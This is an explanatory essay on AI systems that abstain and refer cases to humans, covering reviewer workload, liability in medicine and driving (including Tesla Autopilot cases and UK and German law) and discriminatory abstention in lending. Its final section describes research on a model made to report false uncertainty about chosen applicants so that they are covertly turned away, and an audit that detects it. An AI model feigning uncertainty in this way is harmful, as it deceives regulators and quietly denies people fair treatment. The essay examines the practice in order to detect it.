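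The lender could also keep the old quota. Before it bought the software, an officer might have decided 20 files a day, spending 10 minutes on each of 16 easy files and an hour on each of four hard ones. If the software takes the easy files and her manager still expects 20 a day, she has to fit 20 hard files into the same 400 minutes, which leaves 20 minutes for each instead of an hour.

People can be much less accurate on hard cases than on ordinary ones. The volunteers who originally labelled the Serengeti photographs were about 96% accurate, whereas the participants who saw only deferred photographs were about 60% accurate. The comparison exaggerates the effect because the participants were different people and the researchers had included many of the model's errors.

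Hard cases may also make automation bias worse. In Bondi and colleagues' study, seeing the model's prediction increased participants' agreement with it by 4.5 percentage points when they were confident in their own answers and by 11.6 points when they were not. An officer who decides only difficult files will often be unsure, so a visible prediction may influence her most on the files where the model is least reliable.

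Over the years, she may also lose her sense of what an ordinary application looks like. The lender could counter this by mixing some routine files into her work. If it chose them at random and hid the software's answer, these files could also serve as random checks like those in German tax offices.

### Lack of knowledge and lack of authority

A system may also pass a case to a person because it has no authority to decide, however confident it is. *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (Sarker, 2026) proposes a rule that separates this reason from low confidence. It defines the risk of a decision as the severity of its possible impact multiplied by one minus the confidence in the evidence, much like the expected loss from an error in Chow's rule. The system may decide alone only if confidence is high enough, risk and impact are low enough,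 and its sources reach a minimum level of authority. No amount of confidence can make up for a lack of authority.

Sarker uses "authority" to mean the legal standing of the sources behind an answer. A lender's assistant might find a text that explains late fees perfectly but comes from another state or from a repealed law. Under the rule, the system should then report that it lacks a sufficient basis for an answer. Sarker has tested the framework only on simulated decisions, so it is unclear how well a company could score the authority of real sources.

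This is a form of missing evidence, because finding the right statute would solve the problem. Lacking a *mandate*, meaning permission to decide, is a different problem. German law generally reserves discretionary administrative decisions for officials, and a more accurate model would not change that. When a system declines for this reason, its output is a refusal, even if the screen shows the same "no decision" message as for an uncertain case.

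The reason the system abstained determines who should receive the file. If the system lacks information, the file should go to someone who knows more or can find out more. If it lacks a mandate, it should send the file to someone with the power to decide, who may have less information about the applicant than the software does. These may be different people. Anna might understand the translator's accounts better than anyone at the lender, but if the loan is above her limit, she has to send the file to a credit committee, which needs her notes as well as the power to sign.

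The reason for abstaining also affects what the reviewer should see. If the law leaves the decision to an official's discretion, it is best for her to consider whether this applicant should be an exception before she sees even an accurate prediction of what her colleagues usually do.

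## Who is liable after the system hands a case over

Even with an hour and the full file, Anna may wrongly reject the translator's application, and the translator would struggle to sue anyone over it. English and American courts rarely award damages for carelessness that costs someone money without injuring them or damaging their property. Some laws, such as those against discrimination in lending, do create separate claims. The law on liability for handovers has therefore developed mainly where mistakes injure people, especially in driving and medicine.

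Suppose a hospital's software reads head scans. It answers "bleed" or "no bleed", and passes scans it is unsure about to a radiologist. A man comes in with a severe headache, treatment for his bleed starts too late, and he suffers permanent brain damage. He can bring three kinds of claim:

- *Negligence.* He must prove that the defendant owed him a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused his injury by that failure.
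- *Employer's liability*, in the sense of an employer's liability for what its employees do at work. He must prove that an employee was negligent, but not that the employer was.
- *Product liability.* He must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused his injury. In Europe he need not prove that the manufacturer was careless. American courts often judge a design by comparing its risks with those of the alternatives, which comes close to asking the same thing.

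### The software abstains in time and the radiologist errs

Suppose the software hands the scan over within a minute, and a radiologist opens it ten minutes later and misses the bleed. To win a negligence claim against her, the patient must prove that she fell below the standard of a competent radiologist. Proving that she missed the bleed isn't enough, because some bleeds are so faint that competent radiologists miss them. English courts generally don't find a doctor negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would support what she did and that opinion is logical.

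If the patient proves that the doctor was negligent, the hospital usually pays as her employer. The patient can also sue the hospital for its own negligence, for instance if it gave the doctor too little time or information to read the scan properly.

The patient's claim against the developer is the weakest, because the software did what it was supposed to do. He would need to prove that the way it handed over the scan misled the radiologist. It may have, since clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment omitted necessary treatments more often after an AI system deferred than when they worked without AI. If the software listed its abstentions under the heading "no findings", he could argue that the heading was a defect. But the experiment's average effect doesn't prove that the heading influenced this radiologist.

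Like the loan officer, a radiologist who is referred a scan has no recommendation to cite in her defence, and a court may treat the referral as notice that the scan was difficult. She is still held to the standard of a competent radiologist, but a competent radiologist who knows that the software could not classify a scan might look at it for longer or ask for a second opinion. If the software also abstains whenever a patient has moved during the scan, a referral is weaker evidence that the case is difficult.

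A prediction that the software withheld could later be used against the radiologist. Suppose it estimated a 70% chance of a bleed, which was below its threshold, so she never saw the estimate. The patient's lawyers might obtain it, and jurors might treat it as a warning that she ignored. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer. The jurors were more likely to side with the patient if an AI system had found the abnormality than if there had been no AI. The effect may be weaker after an abstention, because the radiologist in the study had disagreed with the AI's finding, while here she was never shown one. The hospital could still protect its staff by recording exactly what was on their screens.

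### When a driver becomes responsible again

Driving law has the most detailed rules on handovers. Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the person in the driving seat is the *user-in-charge* while an authorised self-driving feature controls the car. To hand over control, the car issues a *transition demand*, which requires the user-in-charge to start driving by the end of a *transition period*.

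The Act doesn't specify a number of seconds, but the government must set requirements to ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that:

- anyone who may legally be in charge can perceive the demand, including people with disabilities;
- the period is long enough for her to prepare and take control;
- the car keeps driving safely and legally in the meantime;
- the car alerts her again when the period ends;
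- the car deals safely with the situation if she still hasn't taken over.

While she is the user-in-charge, the way the car drives does not make her guilty of an offence. Suppose the transition period is ten seconds.

| What happens after the demand | Is she immune? |
|---|---|
| At 4 seconds, the car is still driving and runs a red light | Yes |
| She takes over at 6 seconds and runs a red light at 8 seconds while reading a message | No |
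| She takes over at 6 seconds as the car enters a bend too fast, and it crosses the centre line although she drives competently | Yes |
| She does nothing, and after 10 seconds the car stops safely, as the rules require, but blocks a lane | No |
| She does nothing, and after 10 seconds the car carries on and hits a cyclist | Yes, if the car breached the requirement to deal safely with her failure to respond |

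As the last row shows, even a driver who ignores the demand keeps her immunity if the harm results from the car's failure to handle her lack of response. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a defendant must normally prove that she was the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not ended. But to rely on the car's failure, she only has to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

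The immunity doesn't cover offences unrelated to how the car drives, such as driving without a licence. It also doesn't protect someone who tampers with the car so that the feature works where it isn't authorised.

These rules are not yet in force. The parts of the Act that took effect on 15 May 2026 mainly concern permits for passenger services (Digital Policy Alert, *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*). The government cannot authorise any car until a statement of safety principles takes effect, and Parliament still has to approve that statement (techUK, *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*). The law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*).

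The immunity concerns criminal offences, so it doesn't determine who compensates an injured cyclist. Under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the car's insurer pays if the car caused the accident while driving itself, and the cyclist doesn't have to prove that anyone was negligent. But this applies only if nobody needs to monitor the car. In September 2026, Uber and the AI company Wayve began carrying passengers in London in self-driving taxis with a safety driver. *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026), by the law firm Anthony Gold, argues that the safety driver's presence appears to take these taxis outside the 2018 Act. If that is right, having a safety driver makes it harder for an injured cyclist to get compensation.

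Germany's Road Traffic Act has had rules on handovers since 2017. A driver may turn her attention away from the traffic while an automated function drives, but she must stay alert enough to take over without undue delay. She has to do so when the system prompts her, or when obvious circumstances should make her realise that the conditions for using it no longer exist. If other drivers are sounding their horns at her, she may be at fault for not reacting, even if the system never prompted her to take over. The British immunity, by contrast, depends on the demand to take over and the time allowed to respond to it.

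The German rule is safer if drivers notice such signs, but it leaves them less certain about when they may look away. The rule matters less to the person they injure, because the car's keeper is generally liable without fault. The driver is also liable unless she can show that she was not at fault.

German law also requires these cars to record when control passes between system and driver and when the system asks the driver to take over. A similar record would be just as useful for a scan or a loan application, because it would show when the software abstained, when somebody received the case and how long that person had to decide.

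### The system hands over too late

A late handover can leave the driver formally in control but with no chance to act. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, examined 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot hit vehicles at emergency scenes or roadworks (*ODI Resume*, 2022). On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before the first impact. A car at 70 miles per hour travels about 100 feet in a second.

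The figure is an average, so Autopilot may have given up control earlier in some crashes. The average doesn't show that Tesla designed Autopilot to switch off so that the driver would take the blame.

Tesla has a good legal answer to the complaint that Autopilot handed over control too late. Autopilot is a "Level 2" system, which assists a driver who must supervise it the whole time. The driver was therefore legally responsible throughout, and the handover did not change that. In the crashes for which the regulator had video, the emergency scene would have been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact, so an attentive driver would not have needed a warning from the car.

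But the same evidence suggests that the design did not keep drivers attentive. In the 11 crashes with detailed data, the cars had registered the drivers' hands on the wheel, yet none of the drivers took evasive action between two and five seconds before impact. Nine of the 11 cars gave no alert about the driver's engagement until the last minute before impact, and four of those gave none at all. The drivers had apparently met the monitoring system's requirements without watching the road. The regulator holds that a driver's misuse doesn't necessarily rule out a defect, particularly if the design made the misuse foreseeable.

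The regulator's later analysis, *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), covered many more crashes. In 59 of 109 frontal crashes with enough data, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact, and in 19 of those for at least ten. The regulator concluded that Tesla's system for keeping drivers engaged was weak, while drivers could use Autopilot very freely. It also criticised the automatic steering, which resisted manual corrections and then switched off. This could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving at all. Tesla had recalled the affected cars in December 2023.

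A recall helps someone who sues, but they must still prove that the defect caused their crash. They would need evidence that an earlier warning, or better monitoring of the driver, would probably have prevented it. A claim against the driver only requires proof that he was not watching the road when he should have been. If he was driving for work, his employer is also liable for that negligence.

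In a hospital, the equivalent might be software that monitors patients overnight and abstains only when a patient's blood pressure is already collapsing. The nurse who gets the alarm is unlikely to be held liable, because a court would judge her by what a competent nurse could have done in the minutes that remained. The patient would have a better claim against the hospital if it had relied on the software without arranging for anyone to check on him. To succeed against the developer, he would have to prove that the software could reasonably have detected the problem sooner. He might be able to do this with a record of the software's confidence during the night.

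### The system should have abstained but answered

In April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a T-junction at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and seriously injured Dillon Angulo.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out the facts in its *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the SUV, but it neither braked nor sounded an alert. Autopilot gave up control about 1.65 seconds before the collision, when the car was roughly 150 feet away, and gave only a visual alert.

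The handover came late, but the plaintiffs also argued that Autopilot should not have been available on that road. The owner's manual said automatic steering was intended only for highways and limited-access roads, yet drivers could switch it on where McGee did. The court held that a reasonable jury could find this to be a design defect, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment*. Fannie Mae's software avoids this problem by returning "Out of Scope" for loans it cannot assess.

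There was also strong evidence against McGee. He had pressed the accelerator to go faster than the 45 miles per hour that Autopilot allowed on that road, and he accepted that he was responsible for driving safely. He had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention in three months. After a strikeout, he would often pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and resume using Autopilot. Tesla could use the strikeouts to show how recklessly he drove, but they also helped the plaintiffs because Tesla had recorded them and still let him continue.

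In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists awards of $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. The jurors had heard several arguments, including that the name "Autopilot" was misleading, so the 33% doesn't show how much weight they gave to the missing restriction.

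The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In September, the plaintiffs told the appeal court that the jury had heard enough evidence that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November, Tesla was still asking the court to set the verdict aside, arguing that the driver's recklessness caused the crash (Curley 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

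A California jury had reached the opposite result in *Molander v. Tesla* in October 2023. According to Bhatt and Sargeant, the jurors found that a fatal accident was not Autopilot's fault, because Tesla had told drivers they must keep full control. Neither verdict binds other juries, and the facts of the two crashes differed.

What the developer owes also depends on who was hurt. Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders, but most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that, with the same division of fault, a driver would have collected nothing in most states. If a driver and a bystander each suffer $10 million in losses, and the jury finds the developer 33% responsible and the driver 67%, the bystander can recover at least $3.3 million from the developer, while the driver gets nothing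 in those states.

In the hospital, the equivalent error is a confident "no bleed" on a scan that shows one. If no radiologist opened the scan, there may be no negligent employee, and without one the patient cannot hold the hospital liable as an employer. He must prove that the hospital itself was negligent, perhaps because it never tested the software on its own patients or set the threshold too low. If the hospital has a radiologist sign every answer, the patient can sue over her failure to look at the scan. Her signature may therefore make his claim easier even if it did not improve his care.

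### Was the threshold negligent?

American courts sometimes judge negligence with a formula named after the judge Learned Hand. A defendant who failed to take a precaution is negligent if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm it would prevent and *L* is the size of the loss. English courts consider similar factors without the formula.

Suppose the hospital's threshold is 90%. Raising it to 95% would send another 1,000 scans a year to radiologists, at $40 each, and prevent one missed bleed every two years. If a missed bleed causes $600,000 of harm on average, the higher threshold costs $40,000 a year and prevents $300,000 of harm, so leaving it at 90% looks negligent. Raising it further to 99% might send another 15,000 scans a year, at a cost of $600,000, and prevent one more missed bleed every ten years. That would prevent only $60,000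 of harm a year, so under the formula the hospital would not have to do it.

This is close to Chow's rule, except that a hospital applying that rule can choose whose losses to count, while a court counts the patient's.

In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin doubts that the formula works well for AI. If a hospital buys software because it detects patterns that people cannot see, no amount of effort would let a doctor verify its answers, so *B* has no useful value. This objection is fair against a duty to check each answer, but weaker against a duty to choose a sensible threshold, because a hospital can estimate what more referrals would cost and how many errors they would prevent.

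Htin would also change the rules of proof. After an unexplained harm, a court would presume that the developer was negligent unless the developer had followed a recognised standard for managing risk. The patient would not have to explain how a neural network went wrong. The rule could also reward developers for good paperwork, because a developer can follow every step of the standard and still choose a bad threshold.

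### Was the threshold a defect?

The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It requires compensation for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so a rejected loan applicant could not claim under it, though the patient could.

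Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider, among other things, the product's instructions and how people can be expected to use it. A badly set threshold could make the software defective. If a developer supplies the software with a threshold of 60%, and it confidently misses bleeds that a radiologist would have caught, a court could find that patients are entitled to expect greater safety.

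To show that the software was defective, the patient would want to know how often it was wrong on scans it answered with 60% to 70% confidence, and whether the developer knew. One missed bleed would not be enough, because every threshold below 100% lets some errors through. Pointing to a safer competitor would not be enough either, since the directive provides that a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists.

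The disclosure rules could help him find out. If he presents enough evidence to make his claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with limits to protect trade secrets. If the developer doesn't comply, the court must presume that the software was defective. It must also presume a defect if the software didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

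In technically complex cases, the directive also requires a court to presume causation if complexity makes the link too difficult to explain and the patient shows that a defect, or a causal link, is *likely*. Htin's description leaves out the second condition. The developer can rebut the presumption, for instance with records showing that the threshold performed well in tests on similar patients.

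A hospital can complicate the claim by changing the threshold. Suppose the developer recommends 90%, the software allows anything from 50% to 99%, and the hospital chooses 60% to save staff time. The patient has a good negligence claim against the hospital. He might also succeed against the developer by arguing that it should have expected some hospitals to do this and should not have allowed such a low setting. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* made a similar argument about the roads on which Tesla let drivers use Autopilot. If the hospital changed the software enough for it to count as a "substantial modification", the hospital could be liable as a manufacturer.

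Under the directive, the developer still owes the patient full compensation if a defect and the radiologist's mistake together caused the injury, although it may be able to recover part of that from the hospital. It can pay less if the patient himself was at fault.

The European Commission also wanted to make negligence claims easier. In 2022 it proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and sometimes presume that a defendant's fault had caused a system's output. The Commission withdrew it in 2025. A patient who sues the hospital for carelessly choosing a threshold therefore depends on national rules of proof, which may help him much less than the rules that apply to his claim against the developer.

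### The system abstains so often that care is delayed

Caution can also injure patients if the software refers more scans than radiologists can read. Suppose the hospital's radiologists can read 150 referred scans a day. At a threshold of 90%, the software refers 120 a day, and the radiologists finish them by evening. If the hospital raises the threshold to 95%, the software refers 200 a day. The queue then grows by 50 scans a day, and 250 are waiting after five days. If the man with the headache joins the queue at that point, nobody opens his scan until the next day.

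If a scan that the software referred waits too long in the queue, the radiologist who eventually reads it has probably done nothing wrong, unless she had a reason to read it sooner. The patient's best claim is against the hospital, which knew how many scans the software referred and how many its staff could read. A court would probably ask whether the hospital had some way to move urgent cases forward. Limited money and staff are a partial defence in many countries, but a less convincing one if the hospital caused the queue by changing a setting in the software.

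A hospital can also be liable for what it tells waiting patients. In *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018), a receptionist told a man with a head injury that he would have to wait four or five hours, although a nurse would have seen him within about half an hour. He went home and suffered brain damage from a bleed. The UK Supreme Court held that giving him this misleading information was negligent. The judgment was about the information, not the length of the wait, but it would be relevant to a hospital whose screen showed "analysis complete" when the software had abstained and nobody had looked at the scan.

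Proving that the delay caused the injury may be the hardest part. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's negligence delayed a man's cancer treatment and reduced his chance of surviving for ten years from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected his claim because he would probably not have survived that long even with prompt treatment. If prompt treatment would have given the patient with the bleed only a 40% chance of a full recovery, he could lose for the same reason, even if the queue was unreasonable.

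A claim against the developer is uncertain. If the software refers far more scans than the developer promised, the hospital may have a claim under its contract. The patient would have to argue that the software was unsafe because it abstained too much. The developer would reply that each abstention only returned the scan to the radiologists, who would have read it without the software. That reply is strong if the hospital kept its radiologists, but weaker if the developer had advised it to employ fewer.

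### Blame and payment

Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who is blamed for a system's failure despite having little control over it. This person protects the technology and the company behind it, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the people inside. The related term *liability sink* concerns legal liability and is often applied to clinicians, who may be held liable for an AI system's mistakes.

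Htin's main example of a crumple zone is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, after its software failed to classify her correctly. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television programme, with negligent homicide, while Uber settled with the victim's family. Htin argues that people inevitably lose concentration when they monitor a machine that is usually right. That explains part of the driver's behaviour, but she chose to watch television, so she had more control than the term "crumple zone" suggests.

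Of the four cases, a late handover fits the idea best, because the person receives control when they can do almost nothing with it. A timely referral fits only if the reviewer lacked a real chance to decide well. Unless the organisation made somebody sign for it, a confident wrong answer usually doesn't fit, because no reviewer saw the case. When abstentions create a queue, patients may complain about the radiologist, but their legal claim is mainly against the hospital.

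Abstention can also relieve reviewers of blame for how they respond to an algorithm's recommendation. Htin describes social workers who are blamed for ignoring the data if they overrule an algorithm and a tragedy follows, and for enforcing bias if they follow it and it discriminates. When the system abstains without showing a prediction, they have no recommendation to overrule or follow, though they may still be the only people named in the file.

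The law doesn't always make such people bear all the liability. The jury in *Benavides* held the developer partly responsible even though the driver had been very careless, and the planned British immunity would protect drivers from prosecution for what the car does before they can take over. A hospital normally pays for its employees' negligence, so an employed radiologist may lose her reputation, or even her licence, without paying any damages. She would then be a moral crumple zone but not a liability sink. A self-employed radiologist is more exposed because the claim is against her personally. Even if her insurer pays, it may raise her premium the following year.

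## When abstention falls unequally or is used as a pretext

A loan applicant who suffers only a delay or a rejection can rarely sue for negligence, but she may have a claim in discrimination law if the lender's system treats people like her worse than others. Applying the same confidence threshold to everyone can still have this effect. Suppose 800 of the lender's 1,000 applicants are white and 200 belong to ethnic minorities. The system refers 120 of the white applicants (15%) and 80 of the others (40%). Nobody at the lender chose this result, and the system may not record ethnicity.

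### Why one threshold affects groups differently

One cause of unequal abstention is that the model's training data includes fewer people like the minority applicants. O'Neill and Costello (2026), in *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, sorted the people in an income dataset into groups that shared every recorded characteristic. They found that 37% of non-white people were in groups of 25 or fewer, compared with 9% of white people.

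A small group justifies less confidence even if its record is perfect. If *K* of *N* similar borrowers have defaulted, a standard estimate of the chance of default is (*K* + 1)/(*N* + 2). With no defaults among 100 borrowers, the estimate is about 1%. With no defaults among three, it is 20%. A system with a 90% confidence threshold would approve an applicant from the larger group and refer one from the smaller group, although no borrower in either group has defaulted.

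Many models avoid such unreliable estimates by merging small groups into larger ones. An unusual applicant may then get a confident answer based on people who aren't much like her. Sparse data can therefore cause too few referrals as well as too many.

The records may also be worse. Sargeant and colleagues note that past discrimination in lending can leave some applicants with noisy or incomplete credit histories. Collecting more files from the same group won't help much if each file is still thin.

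Finally, a model's confidence can be calibrated overall and still be wrong for one group. In the earlier example, the system would have been right on 150 of the 200 files it referred. Suppose it was 75% confident about each of them, which looks calibrated. If those 150 files were 74 of the 80 minority files (92.5%) and 76 of the 120 white ones (63%), the minority applicants should have cleared the 90% threshold.

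Groups don't always differ in this way. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested models that predict how pupils will answer mathematics questions, with a target abstention rate of 20%. The models abstained on 19–22% of cases for every gender, but the rate rose from 15–18% for younger pupils to 22–29% for older ones. The paper attributes the rise to harder questions, which is plausible. A lender might say that some applicants' files are harder to assess, but it would still have to explain whether the difficulty comes from the applicants' finances or from its own data.

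Unequal referral also weakens privacy. In the lender's example, 40% of referred applicants belong to minorities, compared with 15% of those the system decides itself. Knowing that an applicant was referred therefore reveals something about her likely ethnicity. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026), which proposes a new way to choose cases for referral, warns of this kind of leak in loan systems.

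### Accuracy gaps among the decided cases

Abstention can also widen the accuracy gap between groups in the cases the system does decide. In an early test, *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), Jones, Sagawa and colleagues raised the confidence threshold for answering in models for five datasets of photographs, X-rays and texts. Average accuracy rose on all five, but accuracy for the worst-served groups rose less than for others or fell.

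One task, MultiNLI, was to judge how two sentences are logically related. When the model answered only half the cases, its accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 percentage points to 20. On CelebA, where the task was to identify hair colour in photographs, accuracy for the worst group fell as the model abstained more.

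Abstaining can lower a model's accuracy for a group it gets wrong more than half the time, because its least confident answers to a yes-or-no question are right about half the time. Suppose the model is right about 40 of 100 people in a group and abstains on 40 of the 100, including 20 it had right. It is then right about 20 of the remaining 60, so its accuracy falls from 40% to 33%. In a group where it is right about 90 of 100, abstaining on ten people, including five it had right, raises its accuracy to 94%. Jones and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about how confidence is distributed, abstention raises accuracy for a group if the model is initially right about it more than half the time, and otherwise lowers it.

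One of their datasets includes patients with fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model may learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid. It then fails on patients who have fluid but no tube, some of whom are still undiagnosed. Raising the confidence threshold did not reliably help these patients, because the model was often confident and wrong about them.

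Jones and colleagues chose datasets on which models were known to rely on misleading cues, so their results don't show how common the problem is. But Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, found a similar problem in predictions of income, a task closer to lending. With ordinary abstention on about a fifth of cases, overall accuracy rose from 78% to 83%. However, the rate at which the model wrongly predicted that high earners had low incomes fell only for white men, and the gap in this rate between them and Black women widened to 40 percentage points.

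### Technical remedies

Jones and colleagues' remedy is to make the model about equally accurate for all groups before adding abstention. When they trained models to perform well on whichever group was doing worst, abstention improved accuracy for every group. This training requires knowing which group each person in the data belongs to, and a lender may not have that information.

A method by Lenders and colleagues instead checks for unfair predictions as well as uncertain ones. If a prediction fits a pattern of worse results for some group, the system compares the person with the ten most similar white men and the ten most similar people from other groups. If the comparison suggests discrimination and the model is confident, the system refers the case with an explanation. This cut the 40-point gap to 20 points, with 80% overall accuracy. The improvement was smaller on reoffending data.

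The explanation could help a reviewer decide whether to keep a prediction. In one example, the model predicted low incomes for two Black women in their thirties who worked in management. Many of the white men compared with the first woman had more education and worked longer hours, so a reviewer might keep her prediction. The men compared with the second woman matched her on both, so a reviewer might reverse hers. Lenders and colleagues did not test whether real reviewers would do this.

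O'Neill and Costello would have a system abstain only when there is enough evidence to rule out both answers. If exactly 50 of 100 identical borrowers defaulted, either answer would be wrong for half of them. For a small group, their method relies on the broader groups its members belong to, so it would not send an applicant to an officer merely because she is unusual, although the broader groups may be a poor guide to her.

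Equalising a statistic across groups can make outcomes less equal. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, gave people conformal sets, the lists of likely answers described earlier, to help them with three tasks. The sets helped more with some groups of cases than with others. When the researchers adjusted the sets to contain the right answer equally often for every group, this inequality grew, because groups that were harder for the model needed longer lists, which helped people less. In a lending system, a list containing both "will repay" and "will default" is an abstention, so the same adjustment would probably refer the harder group even more often.

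### Is the threshold unlawful discrimination?

The UK's Equality Act 2010 forbids discrimination based on race, sex, disability and other protected characteristics in services to the public, including lending. It applies whether or not a human was meaningfully involved in the decision, so it may protect a referred applicant who has no safeguards under data protection law.

*Direct discrimination* means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, or because of something that corresponds exactly to it, as pregnancy does to being female. Apart from narrow exceptions, good reasons are no defence. Sargeant and colleagues think a confidence threshold is unlikely to count as direct discrimination, because low confidence has many causes, including poor data, conflicting evidence and a badly fitting model, and so is too loosely connected with ethnicity. They accept that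 this is unsettled, because other scholars argue that some algorithms discriminate directly by relying on close proxies.

They consider *indirect discrimination* more likely. This occurs when a neutral rule puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage and the organisation cannot justify the rule.

1. The applicant identifies a "provision, criterion or practice" that applies to everyone. Here it is the rule that the system abstains below a certain level of confidence.
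2. She shows that the rule puts her group, and her, at a particular disadvantage. The lender refers 40% of minority applicants and 15% of white ones, and referred applicants wait longer and depend more on which officer they get. Her case is stronger if the cause is poor calibration that the lender could have corrected.
3. The lender must show that the rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Preventing wrongful rejections is a plausible aim, but the lender needs evidence that its officers actually make fewer mistakes on these files, and that no less discriminatory alternative would do.

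Sargeant and colleagues suggest three alternatives: recalibrating the model, setting a different threshold for each group, and replacing abstention with warnings (selective friction). They argue that none of these puts applicants on a separate track. This is true of selective friction where, as in their study, an officer decides every application. But recalibration and group thresholds only change which applicants are referred. Selective friction would also leave two tracks at a lender whose software decides 800 applications alone, because the other 200 would still wait for an officer.

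Setting different thresholds for different groups also carries a legal risk. Suppose the lender refers white applicants below 90% confidence but minority applicants only below 80%. A white applicant at 85% then goes to manual review because of her ethnicity. If referral is a disadvantage, as the argument assumes, this looks like direct discrimination, which the lender cannot justify. Recalibrating scores by group is easier to defend because 90% then means the same for every group, but it still uses ethnicity to process applications. The method of Lenders and colleagues may have the same problem, since it sometimes automatically reverses an uncertain prediction that looks unfair to someone of a particular race or sex.

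Friction could also be unlawful. The warnings would fall on the same groups as the abstentions, and an officer might count a warning against the applicant. Sargeant and colleagues worry most about officers rejecting applicants the model had tentatively favoured, because friction would harm the people it was meant to protect if this happened more often to minority applicants. They still think friction is easier to justify than abstention, because the officer keeps the prediction and the applicant stays in the ordinary process. They concede that nobody has shown that friction improves decisions, and call for research on whether officers respond to the warnings differently for different groups.

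### Applicants who would rather be judged by a person

The claim that human review disadvantages people is less convincing for someone like the self-employed translator, who would much rather have Anna read her file than have software reject her. Data protection law even treats access to a person as a safeguard, so it seems odd to count human review as a harm.

Suppose the software would have approved 50 of the 80 referred minority applicants immediately and rejected 30. Two weeks later, the officers approve 45 of the 50 and 10 of the 30. As a group, these applicants receive 55 loans instead of 50. But 45 people wait two weeks for a loan they could have had at once, and five are refused a loan the software would have approved. Whether referral put the group at a disadvantage depends on whether a court looks at delay or at the final result.

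The UK Supreme Court held in *Essop v Home Office* (2017) that a rule can be indirectly discriminatory without harming every member of a group, but the person who sues must have suffered the disadvantage herself. One of the five could make a good argument that she did, if she could find out that the software would have approved her. The ten who gained a loan suffered little disadvantage beyond the wait.

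Sargeant and colleagues don't claim that machines decide better than people or that delay for human review is always bad. Their objection to unequal referral is strong if the people referred get a three-minute review from Ben, but fairly weak if they promptly get an hour-long review from Anna.

### What a public body has to find out

Public authorities in Britain also have a *public sector equality duty* under section 149 of the Equality Act, which requires them to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. A private lender has no equivalent duty to investigate before anyone complains.

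In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal applied this duty to automated facial recognition. The police had breached it by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, even though nobody had proved that it was. The manufacturer had kept details of the software confidential for commercial reasons, but the court held that this did not relieve the police of their own duty.

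The duty applies when an authority buys a system and for as long as the system is in use. A benefits office would need to ask the supplier how often the system abstains for different groups and whether its confidence is equally reliable for each. It would also have to keep checking, since the answers could change as the mix of claimants changes.

### Pretended uncertainty

An institution can also make a model falsely report uncertainty about people the institution selects, while the model's answers stay accurate, as *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) shows. In the paper's hypothetical example, a lender wants to avoid certain applicants without openly rejecting them. It labels them "uncertain" and sends them into a review so burdensome that many give up. A regulator would see few rejections and a model that performs well.

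Sargeant and colleagues doubt that this is direct discrimination mainly because the low confidence is a side effect of poor data. That reason would not apply if the lender chose these people by race, because the lender would then have created the low confidence on account of race.

Rabanser and colleagues propose an audit to detect when a model's confidence is too low. The auditor runs the model on reference cases whose correct answers are known, sorts the predictions into bands by stated confidence, and compares each band's confidence with its accuracy. If the model's stated confidence is 60% for a set of files but it gets 90% of them right, its confidence is too low, and the cause might be deliberate or accidental.

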